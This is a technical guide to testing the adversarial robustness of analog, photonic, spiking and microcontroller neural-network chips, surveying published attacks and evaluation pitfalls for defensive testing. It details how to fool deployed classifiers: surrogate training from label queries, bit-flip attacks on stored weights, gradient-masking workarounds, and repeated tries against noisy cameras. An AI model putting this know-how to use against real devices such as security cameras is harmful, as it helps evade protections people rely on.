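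Two larger networks gave similar results in simulation. One sorted photographs into 10,000 species of plants and animals. The other was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, far too many for the physical chip. It judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The simulated analog chip was again the hardest to fool, but the text attack is difficult to interpret. It is supposed to preserve the meaning of a sentence, yet it changed one question about visiting museums and art galleries to "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?" A person might not give the altered question its original label either, in which case the network hasn't made a mistake.

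### Chips that use light or spikes

Photonic chips multiply with light instead of electric current, and they too have analog errors. Lu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlikely Hero*, argue that some of these errors can defend a network. Their case study is a multi-core photonic chip design that keeps its weights in ordinary electronic memory and converts them to light for each calculation.

Their attacker changes the stored weights, not the images. The attacker uses gradients to find the bit whose reversal would do the most damage, flips it, then recalculates and repeats for up to 100 bits. Flipping the first bit of a weight changes its value the most. In a 4-bit weight, it can turn −3 into 5.

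The defence stores the most sensitive weights in a unary code, which represents a number by how many ones it contains. The code 11110000 stands for 4, and flipping any bit changes the value by only one. An 8-bit weight would need 255 bits in this form, so Lu and colleagues use it for only a few weights and shorten the codes. A second step checks groups of weights for tampering and replaces any suspicious group with a typical value chosen in advance.

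In slides from 2025, Lu and colleagues report that VGG-8 kept 83% to 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 2% more memory, while earlier defences kept 25% to 80%. These results aren't comparable with those of Roy and colleagues or Lammie and colleagues, because a network that withstands altered weights may still fail on altered images. The protection also comes from low precision and from how the memory encodes and replaces weights, rather than from random errors in the light.

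Earlier optical work did deal with altered images. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, based a defence on an optical coprocessor that computes

$$y=|Ux|^2$$

where $U$ is a large table of fixed random numbers that nobody knows, including the chip's owner. The attacker needs $U$ to calculate exact gradients. Light detectors measure brightness but not phase, the position of a light wave in its cycle, which makes $U$ hard to work out from the outputs. Cappelli and colleagues consider it impossible to recover precisely enough when the table is large.

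A tester should try to break that claim. *ROPUST* (2021), a later defence with the same kind of coprocessor, includes an attempt to recover the hidden numbers by phase retrieval, which reconstructs the missing phases from brightness measurements. The tester can also train a surrogate on the chip's outputs without recovering $U$. Cappelli and colleagues report that their system also improves resistance to black-box attacks, but that result again depends on how strong the attacks were.

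Chips that run spiking networks, which communicate in brief pulses, often take input from cameras that report individual changes in brightness, called events, instead of full pictures. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (2021) describes attacks made in simulation and then run on a physical chip, SynSense's Speck2b. The simulated attacks could add or remove events in discrete time steps, but the chip receives events in continuous time, and for simplicity the researchers left out the removals when they attacked it. The attack on the chip was therefore weaker than the one in simulation. A tester should also run the weakened attack in simulation, so that the two scores are comparable.

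### A microcontroller that gives only labels

Few products show their scores. Huckelberry and colleagues assumed an attacker who has temporary access to a microcontroller, knows that it uses 8-bit numbers, and can see only the output label. The attacker disconnects the camera and feeds images directly into the camera interface, then reads the label from a pin on the chip, which might go high when the device detects a person.

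The attacker first has to train a surrogate that imitates the network. Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 images to the device, recorded the labels, and trained an ordinary full-precision network, pretrained on ImageNet, to give the same labels. The surrogate could have a different architecture from the target. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates agreed with the device on about 83% of images, which was enough for the attack to work. Images made by running PGD on a surrogate, with a limit of 8/255, cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.30% to 38.00%.

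The 50,000 images came from the data used to train the target, and CIFAR-10's training set contains 50,000 images. A real attacker would have to collect similar pictures and might get a poorer surrogate. The attacker doesn't need correct labels, though, because the device supplies the labels.

The following table compares the attack with others on 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks. The rows below the surrogate attacks come from Costa and Pinto, and the last column gives the largest change to a colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

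| Attack | What the attacker sees | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, then PGD | Labels | 85.30% | 38.00% | 0.03 |
| Surrogate, then FGSM | Labels | 85.30% | 50.00% | 0.03 |
| ZOO | Scores | 87.50% | 87.50% | 0.00 |
| Square, $L_2$ | Scores | 87.50% | 67.80% | 0.22 |
| Square, $L_\infty$ | Scores | 87.50% | 82.30% | 0.01 |
| Boundary | Labels | 87.50% | 6.50% | 0.08 |
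| GeoDA | Labels | 87.50% | 13.00% | 0.08 |

Huckelberry and colleagues emphasise that their attack beats every score-based attack by more than 20 points, even though their attacker sees less. However, the attacks were not allowed equally large changes to the image. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.74. The average distance was 0.75 for the $L_2$ version of Square and 0.36 for the $L_\infty$ version. A fair comparison would give every attack the same limit.

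They also describe their attack as specific to quantised hardware, but by their own figures it caused almost as large a drop on the full-precision network, cutting accuracy from 84.80% to 40.20%. Quantisation instead changes how well the rival attacks work. The $L_\infty$ version of Square leaves the full-precision network at 6.10% accuracy and the 8-bit network at 82.30%. Training a surrogate avoids the rounding that obstructs Square, but it doesn't exploit any weakness that rounding creates.

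The two attacks at the bottom of the table are the most effective, even though they use only the network's output labels. The Boundary attack starts with a heavily altered image that the network already mislabels. It then moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. GeoDA finds a point on the border between two classes, treats the border near that point as flat, and uses further queries to estimate which direction crosses it most directly.

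On the 8-bit network, the Boundary attack changed each colour value by an average of 5.1 pixel levels, compared with 0.7 on the full-precision network. (Both averages are calculated from the total changes Costa and Pinto report.) They infer that rounding moves images further from the border. A simpler explanation is that rounding erases the attack's small steps, leaving it stuck far from the original image. Their transferred AutoAttack images support this explanation. Those images reduced the same 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.80% with an average change of only 0.78 levels, so the border was close and the Boundary attack hadn't found the nearest part of it.

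### When there are only two labels

Huckelberry and colleagues repeated the test on Visual Wake Words, the person-detection task, and their surrogate attack was much weaker. FGSM cut accuracy from 86.10% to 73.40%, and PGD only to 75.70%. The surrogates were also worse, with 70% to 72% accuracy compared with the target's 85.60%. The 50,000 queries covered only about half of the training data, and a yes-or-no answer gives the surrogate less to learn from than one of ten labels.

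The Boundary attack and GeoDA had no effect on this network in Costa and Pinto's tests. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that the attacks fail because the border between the two classes is simple. But both attacks also had no effect on the full-precision version, whose accuracy DeepFool reduced to 7.50% with very small changes to the images. Images that fool the network therefore exist close to the originals, and the two attacks failed to find them. A tester who sees no effect should suspect the attack's settings before crediting the device with resisting it.

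The $L_2$ version of the Square attack reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 91.00% to 64.60%, a larger drop than the surrogate attack caused, but it needs the network's output scores. If the product reveals those scores, the tester has to include this attack.

### What the queries cost

The surrogate attack pays for all its queries at the start. After the first 50,000, the attacker can make as many adversarial images as they like without touching the device. Square, Boundary and GeoDA begin again with every image. Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 queries on each of three boards and calculated how long a CIFAR-10 attack on 1,000 images would take:

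| Attack | Slowest board | Middle board | Fastest board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 3.4 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Square, $L_\infty$ | 67.8 hours | 35.3 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Square, $L_2$ | 135.6 hours | 70.6 hours | 18.5 hours |

The camera connection limits the fastest board to 30 pictures a second. At that rate, a million queries, or 1,000 per image, take about 9.3 hours, and 2,000 per image take about 18.5 hours. These times cover only use of the device, not the training of the surrogate.

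The advantage depends on how many images the attacker wants. At 1,000 queries per image, Square uses fewer queries than the surrogate for up to 50 images. For a single image on the slowest board, Square takes about four minutes and the surrogate 3.4 hours. Huckelberry and colleagues say the Boundary attack and GeoDA need thousands of queries per image. At 5,000, for example, they would use fewer queries than the surrogate for up to nine images, and on CIFAR-10 they succeed far more often.

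A tester should therefore report the initial queries and the queries per image separately. Limiting a product's user to a few thousand queries would stop the surrogate attack as Huckelberry and colleagues ran it, but an attacker who only needs to get one particular picture past the device could still use Square or the Boundary attack.

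## Checking that the measured robustness is not an artefact

A chip can stay accurate under attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak. Researchers who defend ordinary software networks have often mistaken a weak attack for robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven worked by spoiling the gradients that attacks follow. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen newer defences. All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy, even though the inventors of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks.

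An analog chip rounds its outputs and adds noise, and no software model matches it exactly, so an attack on it can fail for even more reasons than an attack on a digital network.

### When a better-informed attacker does worse

Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so if the network's accuracy under attack goes up when the attacker knows more, the attack uses that knowledge poorly.

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, VGG-8 shows this symptom at the largest offset, where the attack made with the read-out weights is weaker than the one made with the original model. Accuracy is 83.43% on adversarial images made with the read-out weights and 73.95% on those made with the original model. At the smallest offset, the read-out weights give the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 51.22%, compared with about 74% for images made with the original model.

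Some of the chip's 83.43% accuracy under attack on VGG-8 may come from images that the read-out model mislabels before any attack, since an untargeted smallest-change attack would return these unaltered. They make up 25.25% of the test images, and the chip must label many of them correctly, because it gets only 10.61% of unaltered images wrong. Without them, the chip's accuracy would still be between 78% and 92%, so they can't explain the high score. On DenseNet-40 they could explain most of the score, because the read-out model mislabels 79.96% of the images, and at least 71 of the chip's 87.69 percentage points would come from unaltered images.

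The same reasoning leads to several tests of a single attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applied such tests to Sabre, a published defence, and found that the original evaluation had failed a basic one. The table lists this case and three others.

| What should happen | A case where it didn't | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Many small steps do more damage than one big step | Sabre was more accurate after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM | *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* |
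| Attacks with full access beat transferred images | Transferred images left 67% accuracy, and the attack with full access left 80% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random changes find nothing that gradients miss | A few thousand random tries cut accuracy below 50% where standard attacks had failed | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Accuracy falls to guessing when the limit is half the brightness range | Accuracy stayed near 40% | Tramèr and colleagues |

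The limit in the last row lets an attacker turn every picture the same plain grey, so no network can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the original attack's failure to unstable arithmetic in the defence's code. A repaired attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 57% to under 5% at a limit of about 8/255.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack succeeds on more images, which would mean it had not run for long enough. At a limit of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually need 100 to 1,000 steps of one pixel level. This takes many runs on a slow chip, but a tester can try the doubling on a few dozen images. The paper also recommends comparing attacks image by image, since an average can hide images on which only the weaker attack works.

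An attack with many steps should be expected to beat a one-step attack only on the model that the attacker works on. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet classifiers, found that adversarial images made in fewer steps usually transfer better to other models. So although FGSM did slightly better than PGD in Huckelberry and colleagues' surrogate attack on a person detector, their PGD wasn't necessarily faulty.

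### Images that stop at the border

Another warning sign is an attack that reduces the attacker's own model to almost zero but does much less to any other model or chip. An attack that looks for the smallest change can produce this pattern even if the target isn't robust. Suppose that a single number describes an image, and that the label changes from "cat" to "dog" as the number rises:

```
100 --------------- 110 ----- 111 ----- 113 ------- 116
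original            model's   smallest  chip's      fixed
image               border    change    border      limit
```

The original image is at 100, and the attacked model's border between cat and dog is at 110. The smallest-change attack stops at 111, where the model classifies the image as a dog. The chip's errors have moved its border to 113, so the chip still classifies it as a cat. An attack that uses its full limit of 16 levels ends at 116, where both classify the image as a dog.

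If the chip's border had moved to 109 instead, the image at 111 would have worked. For an image this close to the border, the direction of the shift matters far more than its size. This may be why VGG-8 kept about 74% accuracy on the original model's images at every offset level, although real images have thousands of dimensions and the border can tilt as well as shift.

The confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, $\kappa$, pushes the image further past the border by lowering the floor of the attack's penalty:

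$$f(x')=\max\left(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\,-\kappa\right)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. With $\kappa=0$, this penalty reaches its minimum as soon as the wrong class draws level with the best of the others. With $\kappa=20$, it keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 20.

Carlini and Wagner tested the effect on two classifiers of handwritten digits, each trained on half of the data. The share of images that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with $\kappa$ and was close to 100% when $\kappa$ was about 20. *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) describes a defence that kept the success rate of transferred images below 20% while $\kappa$ was under 10, but failed when $\kappa$ was high.

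Raising $\kappa$ doesn't always improve transfer much. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, raising it improved transfer only slightly and made the attack fail more often on the model used to create the images. An iterative version of FGSM, which is close to PGD, transferred much better. *TREND* (2020) also found that PGD images transfer better than Carlini–Wagner images with $\kappa=0$. Raising $\kappa$ to 30 improved the transfer of the Carlini–Wagner images but changed them more.

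Huang and colleagues don't report $\kappa$. If they set it to zero, as Carlini and Wagner did in their own attacks, their images stopped just past the border. Their chips need a second test, with PGD at fixed limits such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels and with Carlini–Wagner at several values of $\kappa$. The tester should report the average change for each value.

The effect of a given $\kappa$ depends on the scale of the network's raw scores. One defence that Carlini and Wagner studied made these scores about 80 times larger, so a lead of 20 meant much less there. It makes sense to choose $\kappa$ based on how far the correct class usually leads on unaltered images.

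Recurrent noise makes smallest-change attacks look even weaker. Tramèr and colleagues point out that noise often changes the label of images close to the decision boundary, so a noisy chip will classify some of them correctly by chance.

### When the gradients are no use

Gradient masking is the likely cause when a gradient attack does worse than a search without gradients, or when it gains nothing from a larger limit. On a chip it can arise in several ways:

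| On the chip | Effect on the gradient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Converters and weights round | Zero or undefined | Use a smooth substitute in the backward calculation |
| Noise changes at every run | Different at every run | Average over many runs |
| Output scores reach exactly 0 or 1 | Rounds to zero | Calculate the loss from the raw scores |
| Unknown | Points in a useless direction | Attack without gradients |

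Athalye and colleagues generalised the straight-through estimator into Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which replaces a step that has no useful gradient with any similar smooth function during the backward calculation. They used it against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The inventors' own attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp and cut accuracy to 1% with half that limit.

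They kept the real encoding in the forward calculation. When they used the smooth version in both the forward and backward calculations, the attack became many times weaker, and it failed completely against another defence. This is a good reason to run the chip itself at every step instead of a smooth model of it.

Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2022) faced this problem with analog hardware in *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing*. They measured the noise of real resistive-memory (RRAM) chips and used the measurements to simulate larger networks. The converters have only eight output levels, and the researchers warn that such rounding makes a network look falsely robust to white-box attacks, so they generated their attack images on a full-precision surrogate. Training with the measured noise improved accuracy on these images by up to about 6%.

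A surrogate can also make a network look too robust. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Cherupally and colleagues had already used a form of the straight-through estimator to train their networks through the converters. An attack that used this estimator too would be a better test of the 6%.

**Averaging over noise.** If a chip's output depends on random noise $r$, the attacker runs the same image $n$ times and follows the average gradient:

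$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[L_r(x)\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 25 runs reduces this to 16%, and averaging 100 runs reduces it to 2%.

Averaging the gradient over a few random draws can be enough to defeat a randomised defence. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random, and its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps and reduced its accuracy to zero with perturbations of about 8/255. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, and its inventors thought that an attack covering many of the random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over those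 choices and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Averaging also helps against rounding, if the attacker averages gradients over slightly different images instead of repeated runs. Tramèr and colleagues did this against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so that a tiny change to the image switches many neurons on or off. They averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

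A tester can check the averaging by freezing the noise, which is easy in simulation because every run can use the same random numbers. If an attack fails on the frozen version, it has a fault that more averaging won't fix. Tramèr and colleagues used this check on a noisy digit classifier. Each of their attack images fooled the classifier 90% of the time, and a similar attack succeeded every time with the noise frozen, so the noise caused the 10% of failures.

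A network can appear robust only because its gradient rounds to zero, which makes gradient-based attacks fail. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this problem in classifiers that read marks on voting papers. They were often so confident that their two outputs were exactly 0 and 1. A different loss function solved the problem. A person detector on a chip may have the same problem, because it also has only two classes and 8-bit outputs reach exact zeros and ones sooner than floating-point outputs. The attack should use the raw scores where they are available.

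Attacks such as Square and the Boundary attack don't use gradients, so they should work even if the gradients are masked, provided they get enough queries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that more than 100,000 queries per image is not unusual, while Roy and colleagues gave Square only 30 on their simulated arrays. The same paper warns that random noise was the most common reason for these attacks to fail in 2019. On a noisy chip, the tester should therefore average the scores from several runs before deciding whether a change to the image helped the attack.

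Passing all these tests doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) looked at defences that add noise inside the network. They object to the habit of treating Athalye and colleagues' list of five common symptoms of masking as a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues themselves said that the list may not cover every case.

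Measured robustness is more convincing when several remedies for masked gradients have been tried and none makes the attack much stronger. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran this check on defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. One defence held up well against attacks using its own gradients but failed against substitute gradients and black-box attacks, so it had only masked its gradients. Another stayed robust against all of these attacks. Its true gradients usually gave the strongest attack or came close, though substitutes sometimes did better at a perturbation size of 16/255.

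Many researchers now rely on AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks, including Square. But fixed settings can't account for a particular chip's converters or noise, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same problem in privacy research, where defences against reconstructing training data had looked stronger than they were because researchers tested them with fixed attacks and settings. AutoAttack is a sensible start for a chip, but the tester then has to adapt the attack to the hardware.

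### Repeated tries at a noisy chip

If an image sometimes fools a chip and sometimes doesn't, testing it once underestimates the risk. Suppose it succeeds with probability $q$ at each run and the noise is independent between runs. The chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If an image has a $q=0.2$ chance of fooling the chip on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten tries is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Static variation gives no such gain, because the same image gets the same result every time. A 20% success rate then means that one image in five always fools this chip and the rest never do.

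| Tries | Noise changes at every run | Static variation only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 20% |

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker needs to see only the model's predicted label and doesn't have to improve the image between tries. They tested randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against repeated tries, the usual version, which draws fresh noise each time, was always less robust than one that reused the same noise.

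The average success rate isn't enough to calculate how often an attack will succeed at least once in ten tries. If the attack works 40% of the time on half of the images and never on the rest, the average is 20%, but ten tries succeed on only about 50% of images. They would succeed on about 89% if the attack worked 20% of the time on every image. A tester should therefore run each image many times and calculate the chance of success for each image separately.

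Unaltered images should get as many tries as adversarial ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that one noisy classifier mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit a normal picture until the classifier got it wrong. At a 5% error rate, ten tries on an unaltered image produce at least one error about 40% of the time.

Repeated tries help an attacker who needs a camera to make only one mistake, for example to unlock a door, because every frame is a new chance. A burglar who wants to walk past a camera unseen has to fool it in every frame, and at 20% per frame the chance of fooling it ten times in a row is about one in ten million. Noise that lasts for several frames makes the results less independent, which moves both the chance of at least one success and the chance of fooling every frame back towards 20%.

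### Separating the retraining from the hardware

If a retrained chip resists adversarial images made on the original model, either the new weights or the analog errors could be responsible. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends attacking a similar model without the defence, to see whether changes not intended as protection are stopping the attack. For a retrained chip, this means attacking the retrained digital model.

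The simplest control is to run the attack images made with the original model on the retrained digital model in software. Huang and colleagues had everything they needed for this test but don't report it. It would work best at their smallest offset, where the retrained VGG-8 is almost as accurate in software as on the chip. If the software model also kept about 74% accuracy on the attack images, the chip's errors would have added almost no robustness. At the largest offset, the result would be hard to interpret because the software model already misclassifies a quarter of unaltered images.

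The other control, retraining the original model in software without the chip's errors, avoids that problem. Here is the full comparison with imaginary figures:

| Where the original model's images run | Weights | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Original | 1% |
| Software | Retrained without chip errors | 70% |
| Chip | Original | 40% |
| Chip | Retrained on the chip | 74% |

With these figures, a maker could get 70% by retraining in software, without the analog errors. If the second row were 5%, the protection would have to come from the chip's errors or from weights that had adapted to them. The two effects can overlap, so their sizes won't necessarily add up. The tester should use only images that all four versions label correctly before the attack.

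The tester should also attack both the retrained model and the original directly in software, using PGD with several limits on the size of the change to each image. If both models lose accuracy at the same rate, retraining has moved the borders between classes without moving them further from the images. Old adversarial images may then stop working, but new ones will be just as easy to make. The direct attacks by Huang and colleagues can't show whether this happened, because they didn't limit the size of the change.

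### What the attacks cost on a real chip

A chip's defenders can object that many of these checks assume an attacker with unlimited time. Athalye and colleagues reject this objection for software. If two defences are equally robust, they don't count the one that takes ten seconds to break as more robust than the one that takes one second. But someone attacking software can rent more computers and run thousands of copies at once, while someone attacking a retrained analog chip has only that chip to work on, because other chips of the same design differ from it.

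These checks can take a long time. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All used two million gradient calculations per image. The fastest microcontroller board that Huckelberry and colleagues tested does 30 runs a second, so it would need 18.5 hours to do that many runs. Cherupally and colleagues simulated their networks partly because running a large network piece by piece on their small chips would have taken too long. Their noise measurements apply only to one chip at one voltage under particular ambient conditions, so an attacker might have to repeat them.

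Drift slows with time, so it hinders an attacker less on a chip that was programmed long ago. Under the drift law for phase-change cells, the most conductive cells lose about 14% of their conductance over those 18.5 hours if the attack starts an hour after programming, but only about 0.1% if it starts a month after. An attacker who buys a finished product will probably start that late.

Robustness under limited access depends on what the attacker doesn't know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts secrets in a defence if the owner can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. Converter offsets are a poor secret by this standard, because they stay the same for the life of the chip and an attacker who can measure the converters' outputs can estimate them. Programming errors are a little better, since rewriting the chip replaces them.

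Queries can also be risky for the attacker. Lucas and colleagues assume that they are easy and safe, which is true for someone with a camera on their own workbench but not for someone standing in front of a bank's camera. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest when the attacker has to use the target where it is installed. To measure how much protection the effort of querying gives, a tester can plot accuracy against the number of runs on the chip. If accuracy is still falling when the test ends, the final figure applies only to an attacker who stops at that point.

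## Combining the results and stating what they show

A tester should put the results in one table with a row for each attacker, and leave a visible gap where there was no test. Averaging the results across attackers would give a number that describes none of them. The table below is for the VGG-8 chip with the largest converter offsets in the simulation by Huang and colleagues.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Budget | Chips |
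|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.39% | 73.95% | about 17% | not reported | not reported |
| Retrained digital model | 89.39% | 83.43% | about 7% | not reported | not reported |
| Sibling chip | 89.39% | 62.10% | about 31% | not reported | not reported |
| Target chip, queries only | 89.39% | not tested | | | |
| Target chip, internal signals | 89.39% | not tested | | | |

The success rates are approximate because Huang and colleagues report only accuracy. For the original model, the calculation is (89.39 − 73.95)/89.39, or 17%. This assumes that the attack corrects no earlier errors. If a changed image happens to get the right label where the unaltered one got a wrong label, it cancels out one successful attack, and the true success rate is higher. At most, the attack could have corrected all 10.61% of images that the chip had mislabelled, which would make the rate 29%. These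 are the lowest and highest possible rates for the largest and smallest offsets:

| What the attacker has | Largest offset | Smallest offset |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17–29% | 19–28% |
| Retrained digital model | 7–19% | 44–53% |
| Sibling chip | 31–42% | 30–39% |

The true rates are probably near the low end, because attacks push images away from the correct label. At either end of the range, the strongest attack comes from the sibling chip at the largest offset and from the retrained digital model at the smallest. A maker who tested only with a sibling chip would therefore miss that stolen weights become more dangerous as the offsets shrink.

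The two empty rows are the biggest problem, because an attacker who holds the target chip could probably do far more damage. The 62.10% figure is only the worst result among the attackers tested.

The budget column should give the largest change to an image, the number of attack steps and the number of runs on a chip. For the microcontroller attack by Huckelberry and colleagues, it would list changes of up to 8/255, 50,000 queries at the start with none per image after that, and 0.5 to 3.4 hours depending on the board. For attacks with no fixed limit on the change, such as Carlini–Wagner, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting the average or median size of the change instead of the success rate. When the images go to a different chip, the tester needs to report both the success rate and the size of the change. The last column needs the number of chips the attacker used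 and the number of chips tested.

### The worst attack for each image

Most rows will combine several attacks. A tester could report the attack that does the most damage overall, or count an image as lost if any of the attacks fools the chip on it. Let $c_{a,i}$ be 1 if the chip labels image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The two accuracies are

$$A_{\text{worst attack}}=\min_a\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_{a,i},\qquad A_{\text{worst per image}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a c_{a,i}$$

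Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the per-image method attack bundling and illustrates it with two images and two attacks. Each attack fools the network on a different image, so the network's error rate is 50% under either attack alone and 100% when the attacker can use both. If 100 attacks each fooled the network on a different one of 100 images, the error rate would be 1% under the worst single attack and 100% under the bundle.

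The gap could be large for the VGG-8 chips. If a thief has the original model, the retrained weights and a sibling chip, the three sets of images lower accuracy by 17.06, 40.24 and 27.16 points at the smallest offset. Combined, they would lower accuracy to 51.22% if the weaker attacks work only on images where the strongest one also works, or to 7.00% if each attack works on different images. The published averages are consistent with any value in between. At the largest offset, the range is 40.70% to 62.10%.

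Within a row, the tester should always count results per image across every attack that this attacker could run. Combining rows makes sense only if one person could plausibly hold everything those rows require.

Bundling also assumes that the attacker can find out which image works. Someone with the target chip can try them all, but someone standing in front of a neighbour's camera may get only one chance. Goodfellow suggests that such an attacker could choose the image that fools the most models in their own collection, which here could be sibling chips. On a noisy chip, the attacker can choose the image with the best average over several runs. The tester should then measure that image on new runs, because its average may have been the best partly by luck.

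Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much the choice of source model matters. They trained 60 detectors of faked faces, made adversarial images on each, and tested those images on all the other detectors. Averaged over all sources, the success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for a version of Carlini–Wagner. Picking the best source and attack for each image raised the success rate to 96.37%. It was still 64.48% when they excluded sources with the target's exact architecture or its full set of fake training images.

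Those two rates are upper limits, because the choice uses the target's own outputs. But attacks also transferred more often between detectors that shared an architecture, training data or pretraining. Chips retrained from one original model share all three, so a low average transfer rate over a few such chips is weak evidence of safety.

### Errors from images and errors from chips

A test on a limited number of images has a sampling error. If a chip labels a share $p$ of $N$ images correctly, the 95% margin is about

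$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 62% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way on 1,000 images and 1 point on 10,000. Huang and colleagues don't state how many images they used, but all four of their VGG-8 figures for the sibling attack are multiples of 0.1%, which would fit a test on 1,000 images. If they did use 1,000, the gap at the second-smallest offset between the sibling attack (65.10%) and the retrained digital model (65.73%) is too small to show a real difference.

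This margin covers only how the same chip would do on other images, and a maker also needs to know how other chips would do. In simulations by Lammie and colleagues, accuracy varied more over 1,000 repetitions with fixed errors than with recurrent errors of the same average effect, because each repetition with fixed errors was in effect a new chip.

If the true accuracies of chips vary with a standard deviation of $s$, and the tester runs $N$ different images on each of $K$ chips, the standard error of the average is roughly

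$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{K}+\frac{p(1-p)}{KN}}$$

More images shrink only the second term. Suppose $s$ is 5 points and average accuracy is 62%:

| Chips | Images per chip | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 points |

Testing ten times as many images on one chip hardly reduces the error, but spreading the same number of runs over ten chips cuts it by two thirds. The tester also can't estimate $s$ from a single chip, and three chips give only a rough estimate. If three chips score 58%, 62% and 66%, the 95% interval for the average of all chips runs from 52% to 72%.

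Averages can also hide a few bad chips. If ten randomly chosen chips all pass, as many as 26% of the batch could still fail, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% requires testing 59 chips and having all of them pass.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* was written for software and gives no advice on how many devices to test. Side-channel researchers have already met this problem. *s-MDM* (2026) used four nominally identical microcontroller boards. An attack trained on measurements from one board failed on a target board of another type, and with two training boards the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. The target had a modified power supply, so it differed more than ordinary boards of the same design would, but two devices are still a poor basis for a general claim.

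### A chip-by-chip transfer table

To find out how far one compromised chip endangers the rest, the tester can attack several chips separately and run every set of images on every chip. Here is a table of success rates for four imaginary chips:

| Images made on | Tested on chip 1 | Tested on chip 2 | Tested on chip 3 | Tested on chip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 98% | 30% | 26% | 60% |
| Chip 2 | 34% | 97% | 29% | 55% |
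| Chip 3 | 28% | 32% | 99% | 58% |
| Chip 4 | 31% | 25% | 27% | 98% |

The diagonal fills in a target-chip row of the evaluation table, and the other cells fill in the sibling row. On average, an image made on one chip fools another 36% of the time. If these chips were typical of 10,000 cameras, someone who bought one camera could expect each image made on it to fool about 3,600 of the others. Chip 4 is much easier to fool than the rest, although images made on it fool other chips no more often than theirs do, so the tester needs to measure each pair in both directions. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), a study of software that compares satellite images, reports that attacks transferred from one model to another at 26.59% and in the opposite direction at 12.76%.

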